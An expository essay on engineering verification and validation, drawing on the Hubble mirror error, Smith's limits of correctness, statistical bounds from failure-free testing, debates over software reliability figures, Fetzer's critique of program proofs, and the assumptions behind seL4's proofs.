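# Verification, validation and engineering reliability: how far certainty about a system depends on testing its implementation

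## What verification and validation mean, and what each can leave untested

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a system is fit for use. Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, the written or formal statement of what it must do and under which conditions. Validation means checking that the product does what people need it to do in its real setting. Both matter most for systems whose failure can kill people or lose a great deal of money, such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Engineers can seldom test such a system in every condition it will meet, so they rely on drawings, calculations, simulations, proofs and test results to reason about it. Their conclusions apply to the running system only if these sources represent it accurately in the relevant respects, and it is easy to leave one of those respects unchecked without noticing.

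### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that it would not focus properly. The specification required 70 percent of a star's light to fall within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but in orbit that share spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the cause was the 2.4-metre main mirror, which the contractor Perkin-Elmer had polished too flat towards its edge, an error ten times the tolerance.

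Opticians shape a mirror by repeatedly measuring its surface with reflected light and polishing where the shape is wrong. Hubble's mirror did not have a simple spherical curve, so Perkin-Elmer measured it through a "null corrector", a set of small optical parts that serves as a template by making a correctly shaped mirror look spherical. The corrector had two mirrors and a lens, which had to be spaced to within 10 micrometres. The investigating board found it still in place at the top of the test tower, with the lens 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the allowance. In the board's best reconstruction, an operator setting the spacing meant to reflect light off the end of a metal rod, but the light came back from a cap over the rod that had lost a little of its non-reflecting coating. The adjusting screws then ran out of travel, and somebody added spacers to make up the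 difference. Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror until it matched this faulty template to better than 0.014 of a wavelength of light, a closer match than the contract required.

Two other instruments gave readings that conflicted with the template. One imitated the reflection of a perfect mirror and showed the error whenever staff used it to align the apparatus. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, showed the error in the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed both readings on flaws in the instruments, which they regarded as "uncertified", a term nobody had defined. The board later worked out that the first was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength and the second to 0.02, so either was accurate enough to detect the mirror's error of about 0.4.

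Nobody tested the Hubble telescope end to end at full precision. Such a test could have needed two extra mirrors at least as large as Hubble's own, and would have cost about as much as the telescope's entire optical assembly. Engineers did run an end-to-end test through a 0.3-metre aperture to check that the telescope focused where it should, but they did not try to learn about the mirror's shape from it. NASA's board thought in hindsight that a much less demanding test could have exposed an error of this size.

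Although the telescope did not do what astronomers needed, verification failed before validation did, because the specified shape was right and the mirror did not have it. Perkin-Elmer had verified the mirror against a template, the null corrector, and assumed that the template matched the specification. A good image test of the assembled telescope, which is validation, would have revealed the mistake even if nobody suspected the null corrector.

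### Definitions, and where they diverge

The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2017) defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that a product fulfils "specified requirements", and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The wording differs only slightly, and the vocabulary does not keep the distinction throughout. It gives four senses of verification and five of validation, and one of the five defines validation as deciding whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which is verification by the first definition.

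In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, engineers verify a product against each "shall" statement in its requirements. They validate it against its intended purpose, as customers and other stakeholders see it, in its intended environment. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply both words to requirements as well as to products. For them, verifying a requirement means asking whether it is correct and complete as a requirement, and validating it means asking whether it represents what the customer needs.

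In the safety standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic systems and their software, validating software instead means confirming that it satisfies its safety requirements specification. The chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that if "requirements" means the written specification, engineers have no word for a system that meets its specification but still fails to meet the need. A buyer who is told that safety software has been "validated" may therefore learn nothing about whether its specification was good. For people who build computational models, validating a simulation means comparing its predictions with measurements.

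### From the need to the installed system

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk to a congress of physicians against nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagined a long chain of translations between what people want and what a program does. The people want peace. The president takes that to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes it to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for control systems that monitor radar signals. Several steps later, a technician is told to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. The technician may do this perfectly, but Smith asks whose intention the word "correct" refers to.

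A shorter chain is enough for most engineering. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) builds on the software engineer Michael Jackson's division between the world and the machine. The need and the requirement belong to the world, for example that an alarm should sound if missiles are coming. The specification belongs to the machine, and would say that the alarm should sound if the radar returns match certain patterns. The design model then describes how the parts will meet the specification. The implementation is the system that runs, which consists of code or trained weights together with the compiler, libraries, hardware and settings. The installed system is the implementation operating among its users and neighbouring equipment.

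| Link | What can be wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Need to requirement | Nobody wrote down something that users rely on, or two experts asked for incompatible things | Trials of prototypes with users; review by people who know the work |
| Requirement to specification | The specification permits behaviour nobody wants, or rests on a false belief about the surroundings | Worked cases with known answers; measurements of the surroundings; review by people who know both world and machine |
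| Specification to design model | A system built to the design would break the specification | Calculation, simulation, proof |
| Design model to implementation | The code or hardware departs from the design | Inspection, measurement, tests of the finished article |
| Implementation to installed system | Data, settings, users or connected equipment differ from those in the tests | Tests on site with the live configuration; monitoring in use |

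Smith gives a small example of a faulty specification. A program must factor a number C, and its specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification didn't exclude the trivial answer. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Real specifications leave far more room for such omissions. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator by temperature, wattage, price and volume has not ruled out one that throws projectiles when the door opens. Shaw considers the step from requirement to specification particularly hard, because judging it takes knowledge of both the world and the machine, and clients never put into words much of what they want.

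Hubble's optical design was good, and the fault arose between design and implementation. Shaw's example of a failure at the last step is the outage of July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file and disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. The data in that file were part of what ran, but the company's first analysis, as Shaw paraphrases it, was that it had validated the code in February, the code had run well for months, and only data had been released overnight. NASA's engineering handbook has a related rule that engineers who reuse a product in a different system should verify and validate it for that system rather than rely on its past record.

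In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council committee judged that circumstances for which the specified behaviour is missing or inappropriate cause far more failures, and often more serious ones, than simple coding errors do. If that is right, a good deal of verification effort goes into checking the step from specification to code, which is already the most reliable.

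### Three things that engineers call a model

The word "model" causes confusion here because it has three meanings. A design model is a description, such as a blueprint or a state diagram, that the finished system may not conform to. A simulation is a program that computes how a system or its surroundings would behave, and both its code and its representation of the world can be wrong. A trained network, such as a large language model, is a working part of the implementation, not a description of something to be built.

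"We tested the model" can mean nearly opposite things. A bridge engineer means that nobody has loaded the actual bridge yet, whereas an AI developer means that somebody has run the trained weights themselves, though perhaps not with the prompts, tools and settings that customers will get. Unlike the outputs of most conventional programs, a neural network's outputs are statistical predictions, and Shaw argues that this limits any assurance about them to statements of probability.

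### Two versions of one principle

A claim about a running system is no stronger than the checks made on that system and on the assumptions linking it to the model. Under a strict version of this principle, only tests of the implementation count as evidence about it. A moderate version accepts any evidence, including proofs and simulations, but only to the extent that someone has checked the assumptions connecting that evidence to the implementation.

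Smith gives the best reason for the strict version. He begins with October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar was picking up reflections from the moon, which had risen. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith argues that proving the software correct would not have prevented the alarm. To write any program, designers must first model the world in some limited way, for example as radar echoes and missile tracks. They have to leave almost everything out, or they could not reason at all. They then write both the specification and the program in terms of this model. A proof of correctness establishes that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore shows that two descriptions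 agree, and Smith wanted his colleagues to call it a proof of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". But the computer acts on the world itself, including whatever the designers left out. If nobody thought of the moon, it appears in neither description, and the proof still holds. Simulation has the same gap because programmers build the simulated world from the same model, so only running the system where it will be used brings in what they forgot.

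Smith himself held a less strict version. He thought attempting a proof was useful because it forces designers to spell out their model and often reveals bugs, and he was willing to count a proof as extra assurance on top of experience. But he denied that it could replace experience. The United States was then planning a missile defence system with an estimated ten million lines of code, and a real trial of it would have required a nuclear attack. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

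The strict version leaves engineers entitled to believe very little. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* cites Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. A program that passes a million inputs may fail on the next. The National Research Council explains that physical quantities vary continuously, so a few measurements of a beam support conclusions about the loads in between, whereas a limited set of software tests rarely shows much about behaviour under all conditions. The committee therefore asked developers to argue that the properties they claim follow from the implementation together with stated assumptions about its environment. The argument would normally combine tests with analysis, and it would include evidence that the software in the field is the software that was analysed. This moderate version is also the idea behind the safety case,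 a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Hubble is also evidence against the strict version. Perkin-Elmer's opticians did test the implementation. They repeatedly measured the actual primary mirror, and it passed. But their test depended on an assumption about the null corrector's spacing that nobody rechecked after assembly, so it was no more reliable than a calculation with a wrong number in it. Testing the image formed by the whole telescope would have revealed the error, and a defender of the strict version can reply that only such a test counts. But Hubble's secondary mirror never had a full end-to-end test either. Perkin-Elmer checked its shape by two independent methods, and in orbit the telescope showed no significant sign of the distortion that a faulty secondary would have caused, so cross-checked indirect evidence was enough for that mirror.

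The moderate version is therefore more defensible, but Smith's moon example shows a weakness in it, because engineers can check only the assumptions they know they are making. Running the system in its real setting over time remains the main way to find the others, and no amount of proof can replace it.

### Terms for measuring failure

An engineer needs a test oracle to judge any test, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct. For the factoring program, one could multiply A by B and compare the product with C. This check is quick and reliable, but it would have accepted 1 and 14 because, like the specification, it does not rule out trivial factors.

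The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Smith mentions traffic lights that change when a detector under the road senses metal, and that often miss bicycles because they contain too little metal. Suppose a detector catches every car and misses every bicycle. It fails one time in a hundred on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a bicycle, but half the time outside a university, where half the traffic may be bicycles. The cause is a design fault, present in every copy, rather than wear or breakage, so replacing the detector with a new unit would not help.

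The 1 percent and 50 percent figures are probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act when it is needed. This measure suits equipment that is mostly on standby, such as a reactor's shutdown system. For equipment that runs all the time, engineers use the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. If fifty pumps run for 2,000 hours each and four failures occur, the estimated rate is four failures per 100,000 hours. Neither measure means much without the operational profile. A shutdown system that has sat idle for 100,000 hours without a fault has not yet been tested by any demand.

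## How much can be concluded from tests without a failure

Suppose engineers send 1,000 test demands to an idle shutdown system, and it responds correctly to all of them. They can rule out any failure probability that would have made 1,000 correct responses very unlikely. They can't conclude that the system never fails, because one that fails once in 10,000 demands would probably pass the same test.

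### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. If p is the same on every demand and the outcomes are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher p would make n successes even less likely. It is the solution of n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence it is about 4.6/n. A thousand demands without a failure therefore put p below 0.003 at 95 percent confidence. If one of the thousand had failed, the limit would have been about 0.0047.

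The same formula gives the amount of testing a claim requires. Claiming that p is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 demands without a failure at 95 percent confidence, and about 46,000 at 99 percent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the safety standard IEC 61508 with the same figures.

For a system that runs continuously, the evidence is measured in hours rather than demands. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of t hours without a failure is exp(−λt), and the 95 percent upper limit on λ after t such hours is about 3/t. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at that confidence therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one copy and 34 years on 10,000 copies. Civil aviation applies this rate to catastrophic failure conditions. The requirement is less extreme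 than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

"95 percent confidence" means that a system whose p was at or above the limit would have passed the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, an engineer has to start with some opinion about p from before the test.

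### Waiting for ultra-reliable software to fail

Software doesn't wear out, and a program in a given state always responds to a given input in the same way. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that it can still have a failure probability, because the randomness comes from outside the program. An aircraft's computers receive a stream of changing inputs in flight, and nobody can predict when one will trigger a fault.

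Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers traditionally check such a figure with a life test, in which they run copies of the system under operating conditions and wait for failures. The expected wait for the first failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies.

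| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

If testers stop at the first failure and set their pass mark so that they wrongly reject a good system only 5 percent of the time, they have a better than even chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1 percent, but the test then takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer.

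Testers normally fix the bugs they find, so failures become rarer. Engineers can fit a curve to this improvement, called a reliability growth model, and extend it to estimate how reliable the corrected program is, apparently with less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly along a straight line that falls by a factor of about four with each fix.

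A flight program that reads ten inputs a second can meet the requirement only if it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. The fitted line reaches that level once the testers have removed 23 bugs. After they remove the 22nd, the program would fail on only about one input in 10¹⁴, so finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that has to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

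Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at ordinary levels of reliability. By the 40th failure of a command and control system, its developers had tested it for 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, that ratio had risen to 70. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so testers work longer and longer for smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

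Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is the number of inputs in a mission, multiplied by the time it takes to test each one and divided by the failure probability allowed for the mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that this would help much in practice, because engineers cannot slow down a flight control system, slow programs usually do more work on each input, and testers also need time to judge whether each answer is right.

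A reactor's protection system fits the exception fairly well, because real demands on it may come a year apart while testers can simulate thousands of them. The system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000, since other protections backed it up. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence takes 3,000 demands without a failure.

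### What a clean run adds to a prior belief

An operator can learn from a confidence limit how often a bad system would pass the test, but usually wants to know how likely this particular system is to run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini answered that second question in 1993 with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence.

They represent an observer's belief about the failure rate before the test by a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/b, so it roughly describes the opinion of someone who has already watched the system for b hours and seen a failures. After t₀ further hours without a failure, a stays the same and b becomes b + t₀. The observer can then average exp(−λt) over all the failure rates that still seem possible, which gives the chance of surviving another t hours:

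((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

An observer with no prior opinion might be tempted to set both a and b to zero. This breaks down when the test has produced no failures, because the probabilities no longer add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini instead suppose that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, which amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure this observer should give even odds that the system will survive another 1,000. The chance of surviving 10,000 more hours is 1 in 11, and the chance of surviving a million more is about 1 in 1,000. To give even odds of surviving 10⁹ more hours, the observer must already have watched the system run for 10⁹ hours without a failure. The same starting belief also gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is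 below 3/t₀, so in this case the two approaches give the same number.

Anyone who draws a stronger conclusion from a short test must have started with a strong belief. Suppose the system must have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini looked for values of a and b, the parameters of the observer's prior belief, that would justify accepting it. One such pair is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but an observer with that belief would have given the system a 46 percent chance before the test, so the test raised the estimate by only 4 percentage points. With larger values of a, the observer has to start even closer to 50 percent. At a = 0.5, the starting figure is 49.9 percent.

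Such a belief could still be reasonable if good evidence supported it, such as the developer's record on earlier projects, but these records are short. An observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in all of n projects should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this optimistic, because projects differ from one another and few developers have measured whether their past products were ultra-reliable.

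### Taking the least favourable belief

Few assessors could say that their belief about a program is a gamma distribution with a = 0.11, but they might be able to say something much vaguer, such as that they are 90 percent sure it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only as much as the evidence supports. The statistician then considers every prior belief consistent with that statement, updates each one with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), for example, this result is the lowest confidence the assessor could have, after n demands without a failure, that p is below a chosen bound.

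Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out which prior is the worst case for predicting whether the software will handle its next m demands. Their result can be worked through by hand in a small case. Suppose an assessor has reviewed a short program and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is perfect (p = 0), but has no idea what p is if it isn't. The program then handles 1,000 test demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is to handle another 1,000.

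Suppose an assessor is 50 percent confident that a program is perfect, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. The chance that it will handle another 1,000 depends on how the assessor distributes the other 50 percent of belief over p, the probability of failure per demand. If an imperfect program would have p = 0.1, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, so the assessor can be nearly sure that the program is perfect. If it would have p = 0.000001, it will probably handle the next 1,000 demands anyway. Of all possible distributions, the one that gives the lowest chance puts the whole 50 percent on p of about 0.00088. A program that bad has a 41 percent chance of passing 1,000 demands, so the clean run raises the assessor's confidence in perfection from 50 to 71 percent, and the chance of another clean 1,000 is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or about 0.83.

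The observer with no prior opinion would have said 0.5. The gap between the two figures widens over longer periods. For the next 10,000 demands, the assessor's worst case is about 0.6, while the observer would say 0.09. The assessor's figure never falls below the original 50 percent, however long the period, because a perfect program stays perfect as long as its use doesn't change.

This explains why researchers are interested in the probability of perfection. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment, and argues that sufficiently simple software may achieve this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the related point that good development practice is meant to remove all bugs. Such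 practice is therefore evidence that software may be perfect, but it provides little evidence about whether p is below some particular nonzero number.

The weakness is that the 50 percent came from the assessor, not from the tests. With 10 percent instead, the worst case for the next 1,000 demands drops to about 0.48. Salako and Muhammad also warn that no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. The prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction for future demands differs from the one that gives the least confidence in a bound on p.

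### What must be true of the trials

All these calculations assume that the test inputs represent real use, the system stays the same, the trials are independent, and the test oracle catches the failures. Daniels and Tudor, two consultants on safety-critical software, think these assumptions hold so rarely that engineers should give up the method for most software. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples show people misapplying the method.

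Suppose testers leave out a condition that accounts for 1 percent of real demands. The system might fail every time that condition occurs, so no number of failure-free trials on the other 99 percent can show that p is below 0.01. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/n bound would put the chance of failure during the next day at no more than about 0.2 percent, but the program is certain to fail.

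Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program. Every future date lies outside the range that the testers have observed, so their tests didn't justify any conclusion about it. Littlewood and Strigini also call drawing such a conclusion a textbook mistake. This is correct, but it helps only engineers who know what the inputs are. Ladkin describes an experiment in the North Sea where a team jammed the satellite navigation signals around a ship, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar didn't use satellite navigation, but one small component took its timing from those signals. Nobody testing the radar would have thought to vary them, which is the same difficulty that Smith raised with the moon at Thule.

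Memory is the clearest threat to independence. In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter can go no higher than 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Ladkin defines each trial to start from a known state, with all memory reset, so that it has the same chance of success whatever happened before. But the results then apply only to a system that also resets itself in service. A reactor shutdown device can do this after each command, but many other systems have to retain information about earlier events.

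Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours. A program that slowly uses up its memory and crashes after ten hours would pass every one-hour test. Ladkin thinks the two experiments are the same in the respects that matter. He is right if each trial is a separate demand from the same starting state, but when software runs for days without a restart, Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument. Their objection matters to anyone who plans to shorten a life test by running 10,000 copies.

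Trials can also be too similar. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 scenarios with 100 trivial variations each, and the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together, the testers have only 300 trials, and their limit on p is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related in this way. Salako and Muhammad, summarising such work, report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Littlewood and Strigini consider independence plausible for reactor protection systems, where demands come about a year apart, so one response is unlikely to affect the next.

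The requirement that the system stay the same rules out fixing bugs. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten bugs fixed. Neither has any known bugs, but testers should expect the second program to fail again because of different bugs. A fix can also introduce a bug worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards, so the count of hours without failure more or less starts again.

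Finally, an unnoticed failure counts as a success. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the 95 percent limit doubles to 6/n, which testers can accept. It is much worse if the oracle always misses one kind of failure, because then no number of trials without a failure can limit the probability of that kind. The check on Smith's factoring program had this defect, since it would have accepted 1 and 14 every time. This problem has become more important as computers have become cheaper. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers could now simulate very long tests on emulators, and that the test equipment and the oracle had become a bigger source of doubt than the number of trials.

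### Whether to give software a number

Daniels and Tudor conclude that treating software failures as independent trials with a constant probability p is "fundamentally flawed". They make an exception for some simple cases, such as a safety interlock with no memory, but believe that in general the method gives engineers too much confidence in tests and service records. The aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, DO-178C, supports them by warning engineers not to infer a program's failure rate from the level of rigour used to develop it.

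*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers who decline to estimate a failure rate often end up using one anyway. Its example is a system that fails if part C fails, or if parts A and B both fail. A is software and the others are mechanical. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C has one of 10⁻⁵. Having no figure for the software, engineers commonly enter something implausibly small, such as 10⁻³¹. A and B then appear never to fail together, so the engineers work on improving C. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C, and the engineers should have worked on A or B instead.

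An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to prevent this mistake, and Ashmore thinks testers can often get one. Testers need 4.61 million tests without a failure to claim, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in a million. His team's automated test system ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. The system spent most of its time running the oracle, an executable version of the formal specification. Without the oracle, the software under test could run about a million cases per second.

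Testers can try every input to some small programs, which makes statistics unnecessary. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million input combinations, and Ashmore calculates that 32 cores could test them all within a day. Such a test needs no operational profile, but the oracle must be right and the program must not depend on stored state. For software that monitors a hazard, it may be enough to try every input that should trigger a shutdown. That would give a figure for missed shutdowns, but not for unnecessary ones.

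Ashmore's example is a good reason for testers to estimate failure rates where they can. The opposing sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should just look up a number in the IEC 61508 table and apply it to their software. Littlewood and Strigini also agree with Daniels and Tudor that testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before an aircraft enters service. But they reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that no claim about software reliability can ever go beyond some fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. How low a failure rate testers can establish depends on the system, how many tests they can run, and how confident they need to be.

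For software that runs continuously, Ashmore's 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, or more than 500 years on one copy, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Even that much testing would support a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

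## What a proof about software covers when the software runs

A proof about software can cover all inputs, including those that nobody would think of testing or that testers would need centuries to reach. To construct one, programmers write the specification in formal logic, describe mathematically what the code does, and prove that anything behaving as described will meet the specification. In a machine-checked proof, another program confirms every step. As Smith pointed out, however, a proof shows only that two descriptions agree, in this case the specification and the mathematical description of the code.

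### What the checker confirms

Suppose a program must report the highest temperature that a sensor recorded in a freezer overnight. It starts with a provisional answer of 0, goes through the readings one at a time, and replaces the answer whenever it reaches a higher reading. The programmer specifies that the result must be at least as high as every reading. To prove this, the programmer shows that the answer so far is always at least as high as every reading so far. This is true at the start, when the program has processed no readings, and each step keeps it true, so it is true at the end for a list of any length.

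The proof is correct, but if the readings are −18, −21 and −19, the program reports 0. The specification didn't require the answer to be one of the readings. If the programmer adds that requirement, the proof fails, which exposes the bug. No program can meet the new requirement for an empty list, so the programmer also has to decide what the program should do when the sensor has recorded nothing.

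The specification belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) also include the verifier, the compiler, the build system, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. If any of these is wrong, the program can misbehave even though every step of the proof is valid.

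Some verification tools require users to trust more code than others. Programmers who use the language Dafny rely on an automated solver called Z3 to find proofs, and *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes Z3 as a massive system with a known history of bugs. The proof assistant Lean instead checks each finished proof with a small program called a kernel, so users have much less code to trust. But the kernel guards only against false proofs, not against faults in the compiler or the runtime, the supporting code that a finished program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory.

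### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that a proof could not guarantee a program's performance on a machine, even in theory. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a program loaded into a computer is a physical thing that causes other physical events. People learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never makes them certain.

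Ten researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had promised one when he wrote, in a well-known passage, that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise reported the controversy to mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and quoted the same passage, but a reader noticed that he had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" was ambiguous. If Hoare meant the physical computer, Fetzer's argument applied to him. If he meant a mathematical description of the computer, such proofs are possible, but they are only as useful as the description is accurate.

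Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who would abandon testing completely. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) came close to that position in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the critics, when he wrote that the goal of the field was to "eliminate testing the program on cases". But he also acknowledged that, even after a proof, the machine could fail, its manual could describe it incorrectly, the compiler or the verifier could contain a bug, and the specification might not be what the customer wanted.

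Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a very short argument against Fetzer's claim that real programs cannot be verified. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that any real program meets it, so verifying a real program is possible. This refutes the literal claim, but such a specification rules nothing out, and Fetzer was worried about specifications that rule something out.

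Barwise agreed that nobody can prove mathematically that a model fits the world, but he replied that this is true of all applied mathematics, and people still predict satellite orbits. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and know how they work. Models of a computer's users and surroundings are much worse, as the false alarm at Thule showed.

McCarthy illustrates this problem with a program that controls landings at an airport. One can prove from the program's text that it clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the aircraft land safely also depends on whether the sensors and radios work, whether the pilots obey, and whether any aircraft nearby aren't using the system. McCarthy thought a proof could cover safe landing too, but only if it started from a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft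 behave.

On this view, a proof leaves engineers with fewer things to doubt and makes those things easier to identify. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* makes this case for an actual system. A user who wants to trust seL4 has to inspect only a short list of specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

### What seL4's developers prove and what they assume

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, they also use automatic tools to prove that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Further proofs start from the specification and show that it prevents one application from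 changing another's data without permission, or learning its secrets. The verified code comes to about 10,000 lines.

The developers assume that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as described and that the assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly. In the part of the argument about how the kernel itself uses memory, the proof checker cannot detect a missing condition, so the developers ask readers to trust that they thought of every necessary one.

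The proof also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel. Some devices, such as certain network cards, write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite it. Anyone who adds such a device has to verify its driver, or the proof no longer applies.

The developers know that one of their assumptions is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that could carry information, but the model leaves out timing. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker learning something by measuring how long an operation takes.

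seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or compiler. They also found some in configurations they had not verified, such as the one for multicore processors. All this code belongs to one project, so differences in skill between teams can hardly explain the contrast.

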